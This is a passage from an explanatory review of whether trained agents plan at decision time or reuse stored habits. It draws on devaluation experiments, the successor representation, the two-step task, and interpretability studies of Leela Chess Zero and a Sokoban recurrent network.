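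To tell stored plans from plans made on the spot, researchers change the conditions after training. They can alter the environment so that stored answers become outdated, or keep it the same and give the agent extra time to compute, which would not improve a stored answer.

### Changing the reward

In the three-state example, leaving to the left of A gives a reward of 2, leaving to the right of C gives 10, and the trained policy goes right from every state. If the reward for leaving from C falls to 1 after training, the frozen policy still goes right from A, for a return of only 0.81. A planner that uses the new reward goes left from A, for a return of 2. It also goes left from B and C, for returns of 1.8 and 1.62, compared with 0.9 and 1 for going right.

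The test only works if the planner's model includes the new prize. The agent must also have no chance to retrain, because a Q-learner that keeps collecting the smaller prize will eventually correct its table.

Updating only part of what an agent uses to choose actions can be worse than updating nothing. For example, an agent might store the old $V^*$ but look one step ahead with a correct model. At C, leaving is worth 1, but going back to B seems to be worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, so the agent goes back. At B, it still values C at 10, so it returns to C. It moves between B and C forever and earns nothing.

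### Devaluation in animals and people

Psychologists have long used a version of this test called *outcome devaluation*. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a typical experiment, in which an animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then makes one flavour unattractive by pairing it with illness in a different setting, and returns the animal to the levers, which no longer deliver pellets.

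An animal that predicts which pellets each lever brings should now prefer the other lever, while one that has stored only how rewarding each lever was should not distinguish between them. Withholding the pellets prevents relearning, and using two levers controls for a general loss of motivation.

*A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* reports that moderately trained rats adapt with little trouble, while overtrained rats and people carry on as before. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a model with two systems for controlling behaviour. As *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* describes it, a "tree" system gradually builds a model of the task and uses it to find the best sequence of steps. A "cache" system stores which action has the higher expected payoff, but not which state the action leads to. Like the stored values in the three-state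 example, the cache needs less computation but adapts less well.

However, an animal can fail the test without acting from habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* points out that it may instead have trouble retrieving what it knows or acting on it. Brain recordings can help narrow down the explanation. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, a human devaluation experiment, activity in part of the left prefrontal cortex carried information about the expected outcome, and that information predicted how well people adjusted their choices.

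### Storing where actions lead

Passing the test is ambiguous too, because an agent can store something more flexible than values. The *successor representation*, which Dayan introduced, stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(S_t = s') \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\Big]$$

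The indicator $\mathbf{1}(S_t = s')$ is 1 if the agent is in state $s'$ at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies these discounted visits by rewards. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains, this only rearranges the usual sum:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,s')\, r^\pi(s')$$

Here $r^\pi(s')$ is the average reward for the policy's next move from $s'$. Because $M$ and the rewards are separate, an agent can recompute its values as soon as it learns of a new reward, as *Reward Bases* points out. It can also learn $M$ from its own moves, without a model, by updating the stored visits from a state each time it leaves that state.

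Under the trained policy in the three-state example, an agent that starts at A expects 1 discounted visit to A, 0.9 to B and 0.81 to C. Only the move from C earns a reward, which is 10, so going right from A is worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. When that reward falls to 1, the same expected visits give going right a value of 0.81. Going left is worth 2, so the agent goes left, without having traced the path to C.

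This agent fails when a passage is blocked. Suppose the prize stays at 10, but the agent can no longer move right from B. Its stored visits still include 0.81 for C, so it goes right from A and then pushes against the obstacle forever.

The stored visits are also accurate only if the agent keeps to its old policy after the next move. If the prize falls to 1 while the agent is at B, the best plan is to go left twice, for a return of 1.8. But under the old policy the agent would turn right again at A, so it estimates the return from going left as only $0.9^3 \times 1 = 0.729$. It therefore goes right and gets 0.9. The table gives the returns each agent would actually earn.

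| Agent | Prize falls to 1, start at A | Prize falls to 1, start at B | Passage from B to C blocked, start at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Old $V^*$ with an updated one-step model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successor representation | 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Planner with an updated model | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a similar comparison with people. Participants first see two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting images, which they have not seen since the swap. Both swaps reverse which starting image is better, so a full planner should adapt to both equally well, but an agent with a successor representation should adapt only to the swapped rewards.

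*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments by Momennejad and colleagues as evidence that people have difficulty when the transitions change. Adapting to a changed reward is therefore weak evidence of planning at decision time. Adapting to a changed route is better evidence, provided the agent has not trained on such changes.

### Habits that imitate planning

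A devaluation experiment produces few informative choices, but the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, includes a small test of the same kind in every trial. A participant first chooses between two options. Each option leads to its own second-stage state in 70% of trials and to the other option's state in 30%. The participant then chooses again in that state and receives either a reward or nothing, with probabilities that drift over time.

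Trials with an unusual transition are the most informative. Suppose a participant picks option 1, lands in the state that usually follows option 2, and wins. A simple model-free learner credits option 1 and tends to repeat it. A planner credits the state, so it switches to option 2, which leads there more often. Researchers therefore measure how often participants repeat a choice after each combination of transition and outcome.

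Planning brings little benefit in the original task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won a reward in 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent in 55.8%, while random choice won 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no benefit from planning. When Akam and colleagues tested a simplified version with more predictable transitions and larger differences between the rewards, the planner won 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent 59.4%.

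But in the simplified task, the model-free agent also appeared to plan. When it strongly preferred an option, that option was usually correct, and correct choices lead to more rewards after common transitions and fewer after rare ones. The agent therefore often repeated its choice after a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one, because it already preferred that option. Adding a predictor to the statistical analysis for whether the choice was correct removed this false sign of planning.

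Another problem, which is harder to fix, is that a fixed habit can produce the same switch after a rewarded rare transition as planning does. Akam and colleagues showed this by simulating an agent that treats the previous trial's result as part of its current state. Without a model, the agent learns which option to choose after a reward or no reward in each of the two second-stage states. For instance, a reward in the first of these states leads it to choose option 1, regardless of how it got there.

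A more sophisticated agent keeps a running estimate of which second-stage state currently gives more reward, and makes a fixed choice for each answer. It got about as much reward as the planner, and its choices looked very similar even when the analysis included several earlier trials. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by fitting a full model of each strategy to the simulated choices. That is harder with a real animal or network, because its strategy may not be among the models being fitted.

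The three-state example has the same problem if the prize varies during training and the agent can see its current size. At A, the agent then needs only one stored rule, to go right if the prize is above about 2.47, because $0.81 \times 2.47 \approx 2$. With this rule, it will pass the test with a prize of 1 without looking ahead. An experimenter may think they have changed the environment when they have only changed the state to one for which the policy already has an answer.

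*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a task designed to block these habits. The task occasionally swaps the common and rare transitions, so a reward in a particular state no longer always favours the same option. This rules out the strategies that Akam and colleagues simulated. However, an agent with enough training could estimate both the current transitions and the better state, and store a choice for each of the four combinations.

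### Adapting with frozen weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used a model-free actor–critic method to train a small recurrent network on many episodes of a two-step task. The network carried information forward in its activations and received its previous action and reward as inputs. The better second-stage state changed randomly from one episode to the next, but the transition probabilities stayed the same.

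They then froze the weights and tested the network on new episodes. It still adapted its choices to the rewards it received and showed the pattern that researchers usually attribute to planning. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance. A later paper on the brain, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018), describes such training as one learning algorithm creating another, which runs in the network's activations.

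A frozen policy with a memory can therefore pass a revaluation test that a frozen table would fail, but passing does not show that the policy looks ahead. Since the transitions never changed, the network could have learned to track which state was better and store one choice for each possibility. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations are possible and cite Akam and colleagues' analysis. The experiment shows that model-free training can produce behaviour that looks model-based, but not how the network produces it.

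### Extra time to think

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) define planning by its measurable effects on behaviour. They ask whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. In their view, a planning agent should generalise to new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra computing time. A network that had stored a planner's answers could meet the first two criteria, but it would not benefit from more computing time.

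"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" (Guez et al., 2019) tested whether extra time to compute before acting helps a trained agent in Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The main agent was a recurrent network trained without a model of the environment. At the start of a level, the researchers forced it to stand still for up to ten steps while it kept receiving the same image. It then solved about 5% more levels in a medium-difficulty set, which they had built from levels that a weaker agent failed ten times. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

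Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of the same design and found a gain of 4.7% with six extra steps and a slight decline beyond sixteen. Bush and colleagues also found that their agent solved more medium and hard levels with up to five extra steps.

Extra thinking time helped more in levels with longer solutions. In levels that the agent could solve only with extra time, without it the agent tended to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. Later, the benefit levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that, on medium levels, the network learned better rules for when to think, which would reduce its need for forced pauses.

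The agent also seems to delay acting so that it can plan for longer. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a penalty. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps of a level, and six forced pauses removed about three quarters of the early ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with a pause of the same length, the agent followed the same path as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. When they retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it used this option in place of many of the circles.

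During a forced pause, the weights and the image stay the same, so any improvement must come from further computation in the network's activations. This is good evidence that the agent does not simply look up its first move. But many kinds of computation benefit from more time. The network might compare several plans, improve a single plan, or need a few steps to spread information across the board. A network that ran one sweep of value iteration per step could also choose better with more time, without comparing complete plans.

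*Thinker* (2023) describes an agent whose designers gave it a learned model and a set number of steps for planning with it, so this question does not arise. The designers varied that number after training, which let them attribute the improvement in Sokoban to planning.

To look for a more specific sign of search, Taufeeque and colleagues compared how much thinking time the network needed for each level with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The two did not correlate, so the network probably does not search as A* does, though it could be searching with different rules for what to examine first.

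An agent that plans may also gain nothing from extra time if it normally finishes its search before it has to move. The test cannot be used on a network without memory, such as Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer, because running the network again does not improve its play, even if each forward pass contains a search.

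## Does a chess network that answers in one pass look ahead?

Extra time cannot help a network without memory, so researchers have to examine its activations to find out whether it looks ahead within a forward pass. They have done this most thoroughly for Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained by self-play. Without search, its stored policy was about as strong as Ruoss and colleagues' large transformer.

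### Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. This transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a *token*, as a language model treats a word or part of a word, and represents each one with its own 768 numbers. Every layer has 24 *attention heads*, which move information between squares. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much each square receives from every other square. After the last layer, a policy head scores each move using only the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A value head uses the whole board to estimate the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

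The network learned from games that an earlier Leela network had played with Monte Carlo tree search. Its policy learned to match the search, as AlphaGo Zero's did, and the target was the share of visits that the search gave to each move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). The policy could do this by learning which moves searches tend to favour in similar positions, or by working out part of the line of play itself in the layers between input and output.

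### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where a good guess would not be enough, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a listed best line for both sides. They number both sides' moves in one sequence, so the "third move" is the player's second. In one example, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

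The study kept only puzzles in which the stronger network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave each at most 10%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third move can't be predicted if the reply is uncertain. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. Most involve a sacrifice. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering.

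### Changing one square at a time

Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching* to find where the network stores the information it needs. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for example with a pawn removed or a piece on a different square. Then they ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the correct move became much less likely, the original activations had held information the network needed.

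An obvious alteration would affect even simple rules of thumb, so Jenner and colleagues kept only alterations that cut the correct move's probability to below 10% in the stronger network while barely changing the weaker network's output.

They measured the effects in *log odds*, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a control, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. This maximum averaged only 0.55. In the example, the network's decision to move the knight to g6 therefore depends on information it stores at h4, where the rook will go later.

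The landing square of the opponent's reply did not stand out in the same way. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse.

### From the third move back to the first

Because the policy head scores a move using only that move's own squares, information about h4 can influence the knight move only if some part of the network carries it to the knight's squares. Jenner and colleagues found that one head, the twelfth in layer 12 (L12H12), often does this. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight connects the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller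 effect.

That is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, but in most puzzles the network did not depend on it so heavily. The result reversed in puzzles where the first and second moves landed on different squares, where removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing this one. The head may be specialised for sacrifices.

For a broader test, Jenner and colleagues found 78 attention heads, out of the network's 360, whose weights follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles whose best line continued after the third move, they stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of its landing square. They left the connection to the square the piece came from, so the network could still represent the move. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other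 pieces, or at a random square, made little difference. This suggests the network uses the consequences of the third move, such as what the piece would attack from its new square.

Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. Given the landing square $t_1$ of the first move, it predicts the landing square $t_3$ of the third:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

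Here $h_y$ is the list of activations for square $y$, and the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the number $c$ are learned. The formula scores every square by how well its activations match those of $t_1$, much as an attention head does, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe was right in 92% of test puzzles when it read the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right in only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe itself was not solving the puzzles. The patching results suggest that the network also uses this information.

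### Longer lines and rival moves

All these experiments follow a single line of play. Jenner says in a post, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, that this is why the paper claims lookahead and not search. A network could follow one promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on some safe move without examining any other line. He suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but he had only anecdotal evidence.

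Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines and to positions with two good moves. Probes could find the landing square of the fifth move. Their accuracy was much lower for the seventh move (the player's fourth), but still better than on a random network. Patching the fifth move's square also affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle.

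The results depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 was also more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, was more active in longer lines without checkmate.

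In the right type of position, however, the mechanism seems fairly general. Head L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or three to five. If the network had learned a separate rule for each stage of a line, we would have no reason to expect one head to respond in both cases.

To look for signs of search, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. The result does suggest that each first move depends on its own continuation. But the probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the other more likely. The two lines may therefore affect each other only when the probabilities are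 normalised.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for a newer Leela network, BT4. The researchers approximated each layer with a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time, and measured how much each feature influenced a given move. They then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, only 7% of the combined set appeared on both lists, and in positions where the network was confident, under 2% did. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than those for the rival move.

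The network therefore evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. Lin and colleagues point out that this fits the design of the policy head, which scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends. Parallel evaluation does not by itself show that the network looks ahead along several lines, because a network that recognised good moves by their immediate features could also evaluate them separately.

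### Could these be multi-move patterns?

In the discussion under Jenner's post, a critic proposed another explanation for the original results. A network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the enemy king is in the corner, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6 to block the check or a black knight guards h4. The network would then need information about h4 to choose its move, and damaging that information would spoil the choice, even if the network had only recognised a complicated pattern in the current position.

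Chess networks learn patterns tied to particular squares. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features in MAIA-3, another network with one token per square, that correspond to tactics such as forks and pins and are strongest on the squares involved. Most of Jenner and colleagues' findings are compatible with such patterns. The experiment with piece heads is harder to explain this way, because it interferes with general knowledge of how pieces move. But a pattern detector could use that knowledge too.

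The critic then tested the network on composed chess problems, which are designed to have surprising solutions and look unlike ordinary games. Of 193,704 problems from the website of a German chess problem association, 54,424 used normal rules and had solutions that Stockfish confirmed. Only 1,895 of these had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela's network chose the right first move in just over half of the 1,895 problems. It solved long mates more often than short ones, though we would expect long mates to be harder if it found these moves by calculating to the mate. The output of its value head also gave little sign that the network had found a win. The estimated chance of winning was about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it failed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to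 nearly zero even if the network had picked the winning move.

The critic concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of the network's strength, but accepted that it might occasionally contribute. The result for longer mates is weak evidence for this conclusion, because short problems may be harder to guess due to their more surprising first moves, which the critic also suggested, and not due to their length. The low winning estimates are stronger evidence.

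Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. In many of them, the network may have picked a natural-looking first move without computing why it wins, so one would expect a low estimate. His study had discarded puzzles that the weaker network could solve, in order to exclude lucky guesses. The critic had considered the same filter, but thought people would object that it selected problems that are hard for networks in general. The composed problems therefore show that a correct first move is poor evidence of lookahead, but this applies less to the puzzles in the original study, where guessing usually fails.

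### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues applied the same network's policy head to the activations after each layer, with the contributions of all later layers removed, to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice in some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

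When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on forgotten puzzles, they found the same signs of lookahead, though somewhat weaker. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, removing the single weight in L12H12 did more damage than removing all the others. These results are evidence against the explanation that the intermediate layers were right by accident because they tend to favour checks and captures, which are common in puzzle solutions.

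Quiet moves usually replaced the solutions. About 87% of forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favour safe play. To test whether this preference caused the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations near the end of the network in a direction that made its choice of move less sensitive to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles and raised the success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%.

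Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned caution overrides solutions the network has already computed. The experiment supports this, but with the same shift the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles for which no layer had found the answer. Part of the improvement must therefore come from something else. A network that is more willing to sacrifice will do better on puzzles that reward sacrifices, whether or not it has worked them out.

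The search that trains the network would not have made these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the correct move. The amortised objective allows such mistakes because the benefit of preferring safe moves in most games can outweigh the harm in the rare positions where safe moves lose.

The forgotten puzzles also help to interpret the composed problems. In one, a rook sacrifice wins, but the value head gives the player a 4.5% chance of winning before the sacrifice and 97.9% after it. In another, a queen sacrifice forces mate, and the estimate jumps from 8.3% to 99.3%. By the Bellman equation, exact values would be the same before and after the sacrifice, so the value head has not stored a consequence one move away. Across the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the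 move the network chose in 97% of cases, so one step of explicit lookahead would have corrected nearly all of the network's errors.

This supports the critic's view that the value head often rates winning positions too low until the win is close. But Sandmann and colleagues found signs of lookahead across the same set of puzzles, so a low estimate of the chance of winning does not by itself show that the policy did not look ahead.

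### What would separate a pattern from an algorithm?

According to the critic, lookahead and pattern detection differ in how they generalise. A lookahead algorithm can combine familiar moves into a line it has never seen and judge the final position, whereas a pattern detector must have learned that combination. The critic suggested training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, with one tactical theme left out of the mate-prediction data but included in the move data. A network that looks ahead could play through the moves internally, recognise the final position as mate and predict correctly. One that relies on patterns would not have learned to connect the theme with mate.

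Jenner expected the network to pass if the missing theme was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one such as all back-rank mates. He also noted that passing would be more likely if the two outputs shared most of their computation. In that case, the network could pass because of shared features rather than lookahead, which makes the test less decisive.

Jenner also doubts that there is a clear boundary between pattern recognition and search. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for one exact arrangement of squares, then for its mirror image, then for any piece that lands on a square whose defender cannot safely capture. Each step makes the pattern more general, and the progression ends in a tree search that uses no chess knowledge. He places Leela somewhere in the middle. The critic answered that widening a pattern never turns it into calculation, which in humans is a separate, effortful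 process of moving pieces in the mind.

BT4 does not reliably try every legal move and check for mate, since a procedure that did so would never miss a mate in one. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which BT4 gives an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. Removing one of White's own pawns, which has no bearing on the mate, raises the checkmate's probability to 91.7%. The network's answer seems to come from many competing considerations, any of which can outweigh the winning line. Cruz presents the most far-reaching evidence for multiple lines, but says that this evidence cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

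Jenner and the critic disagree mainly about what to call Leela's computation. Both accept that the network's choice of move can depend on information about where pieces will go later. Jenner expects most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns, and thinks lookahead may account for only a small part of its strength. He also reports that the mechanisms his group found are much less common in random positions, where the network makes most of its decisions during a game.

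## Does a Sokoban agent trained without a model make plans as it acts?

Jenner and the critic could disagree about Leela partly because nobody knows how the network uses information about later squares to choose a move. Researchers have traced much more of this process in a smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, including the weights that extend a path from one square to the next.

### The game and the network

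In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Stepping into a box pushes it one square if nothing is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target. Standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 playing area. The game is PSPACE-complete in general, so no known method can quickly solve every large level.

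Guez and colleagues' main agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It solved more levels when given extra computation time. The agent has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times per move, so it performs nine layers of computation before each action. It also keeps its activations from one move to the next. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a square, the layer combines the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small set of weights (a *kernel*) everywhere on the board.

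The agent learns by an actor–critic method without a model of the game, so nothing in its design specifies that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. It gets rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, and a small penalty for every move.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on 250 million moves and looked for a plan laid out square by square. They labelled each square with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label was up, down, left, right or never. Because the labels depend on what the agent does later, the researchers could assign them only after it had played the level to the end.

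Each probe read the network's 32 activations for a single square and had only 160 weights. Some of the agent's future behaviour is easy to guess from the position, so the control was a set of similar probes trained on the raw board. The probes on the activations did far better. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input helped the control probes a lot but made little difference to the activation probes, so the network had already gathered the relevant information at the square it concerned.

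The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing. Several paths seem to grow at the same time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, a direct but impossible route appears first, and then a longer one replaces it. In another, the agent changes which target a box will go to.

These are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also measured the gradual improvement across 1,000 levels. They made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, and the probes' predictions became more accurate over those runs. The predictions are scored against what the agent went on to do, so this shows that the agent settles on a plan, but not that the plan is good. The agent also solves more levels after such pauses, which is evidence that its plans get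 better.

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The copies whose activations best predicted their future moves also gained the most from extra thinking time. This is consistent with the agent using the extra time to work on its plan, although both abilities could have improved during training without one depending on the other.

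### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. In one type of level, the routes led the agent to the boxes, and in the other they were routes for pushing a box to its target. They made 25 levels of each type and turned them into 200 by rotation and reflection.

Without interference, the agent took the short route. The researchers then edited its activations $g$ at particular squares $(x,y)$:

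$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the list of weights a probe uses to recognise the answer $k$. They added the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for the desired direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with weights from random, untrained probes.

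| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes diverted the agent surprisingly often, and their results for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to steer the agent away from it. The contrast with random probes is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked.

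The researchers specified a direction only at the start of the long route. In the examples they show, the probes then found arrows along the rest of it, so the network had filled in the remaining steps itself.

AI research agents have provided a partial check of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of them the research question, a trained Sokoban agent and the game, but not Bush and colleagues' paper or web access. On average, the group recovered 75.8% of 11 findings from the paper. It did best on the probes and had more trouble with interventions. The check is not fully independent, because Chung also worked on the original study and the language models may have seen the paper in training. However, other research systems built on the same models recovered less than 20%, so memory alone probably does not explain the result.

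The AI agents did not recover the finding that plans grow from both ends. The best evidence for that comes from the network's weights.

### Channels that store future moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a DRC network that Taufeeque's group had trained on two billion moves for its earlier study of thinking time. They found they could read its plans without probes. Each layer holds 32 numbers per square, and each number belongs to a *channel*, which is in effect a map of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels across the three layers by hand.

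In 20 channels, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box off it in a particular direction. Another 10 represent the agent's own steps in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the *path channels*. The other 37 mostly represent the next action or the positions of objects, or have no meaning that the researchers could identify.

Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves ten to fifty steps away. This lets the network plan two pushes in different directions from the same square. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, then moves to a short-term channel.

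To test whether the network relies on these stored plans, the researchers erased a channel's memory by setting its value from the previous step to zero, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends heavily on plans it made earlier, even though it can always see the whole board.

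Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take an action it would not otherwise have chosen. Editing the channels for box and agent movements together worked in 88.1% of 10,000 cases. Editing only the channels for the agent's steps had a lower success rate, 53.2%, because those channels have no effect while the agent is pushing a box. Edits based on probes for the agent's steps had a success rate of only 20.7%. The researchers conclude that probes also pick up channels that only correlate with the plan.

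### How the network builds a path

Paths start next to the boxes, the targets and the agent, where the weights that process the board activate path channels.

Other weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *plan extension kernels*, then lengthen the path. If the channel for pushing right is active on a square, they activate it on the next square to the right. A mirrored set extends paths backwards from the targets. These kernels contain part of a model of the game, since they encode where a box ends up after each push. Information can travel one square per layer, so with nine layers a path can grow by at most nine squares from each end before each move.

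Other kernels let a path turn. They are weaker than the kernels for going straight, so a path tends to continue in its current direction until something blocks it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the path from running through them.

The same kernels can also remove a path. They pass on both positive and negative values, so a negative value at a wall spreads back along the squares that led there and weakens the whole dead end. In one 20 by 20 level, the path growing back from the target goes straight on at a junction, turns at a wall and runs into a second wall. Negative values then spread back towards the junction, and the path continues in the other direction until it meets the one coming from the box.

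When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term channels. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses, such as choosing between routes.

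The agent settles on one route because its signals for different directions on the same square suppress each other. If a box has two equally long routes, both are active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The agent's channels then turn the box's path into a path for the agent. They copy the box's path, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box to push it, and add the walk to the box. The last steps of the computation select the planned move at the agent's current position. Once the agent has moved, its new position on the board cancels the part of the plan it has just carried out.

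### A stored procedure

The DRC network's weights contain a procedure for finding answers, whereas the frozen policy in the three-state example stored only the answers that value iteration had found during training. The weights specify how to start, extend, block and discard a path, and the same kernels apply to every square of every level. The path for a given level exists only in the activations, so the network has to build it when it plays that level.

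The process resembles value iteration in that the effect of a target spreads backwards over the board one square at a time, as the effect of the reward at C spread back to A. Here, though, the spreading happens during play. Training has amortised the discovery of the planning method, but the agent still has to do the planning each time.

Bush and colleagues show examples in which their agent forms plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appear and disappear during play. They chose levels unlike those in training, so the agent is unlikely to have learned a response to each change, and stored answers alone would be of little use when the route changed.

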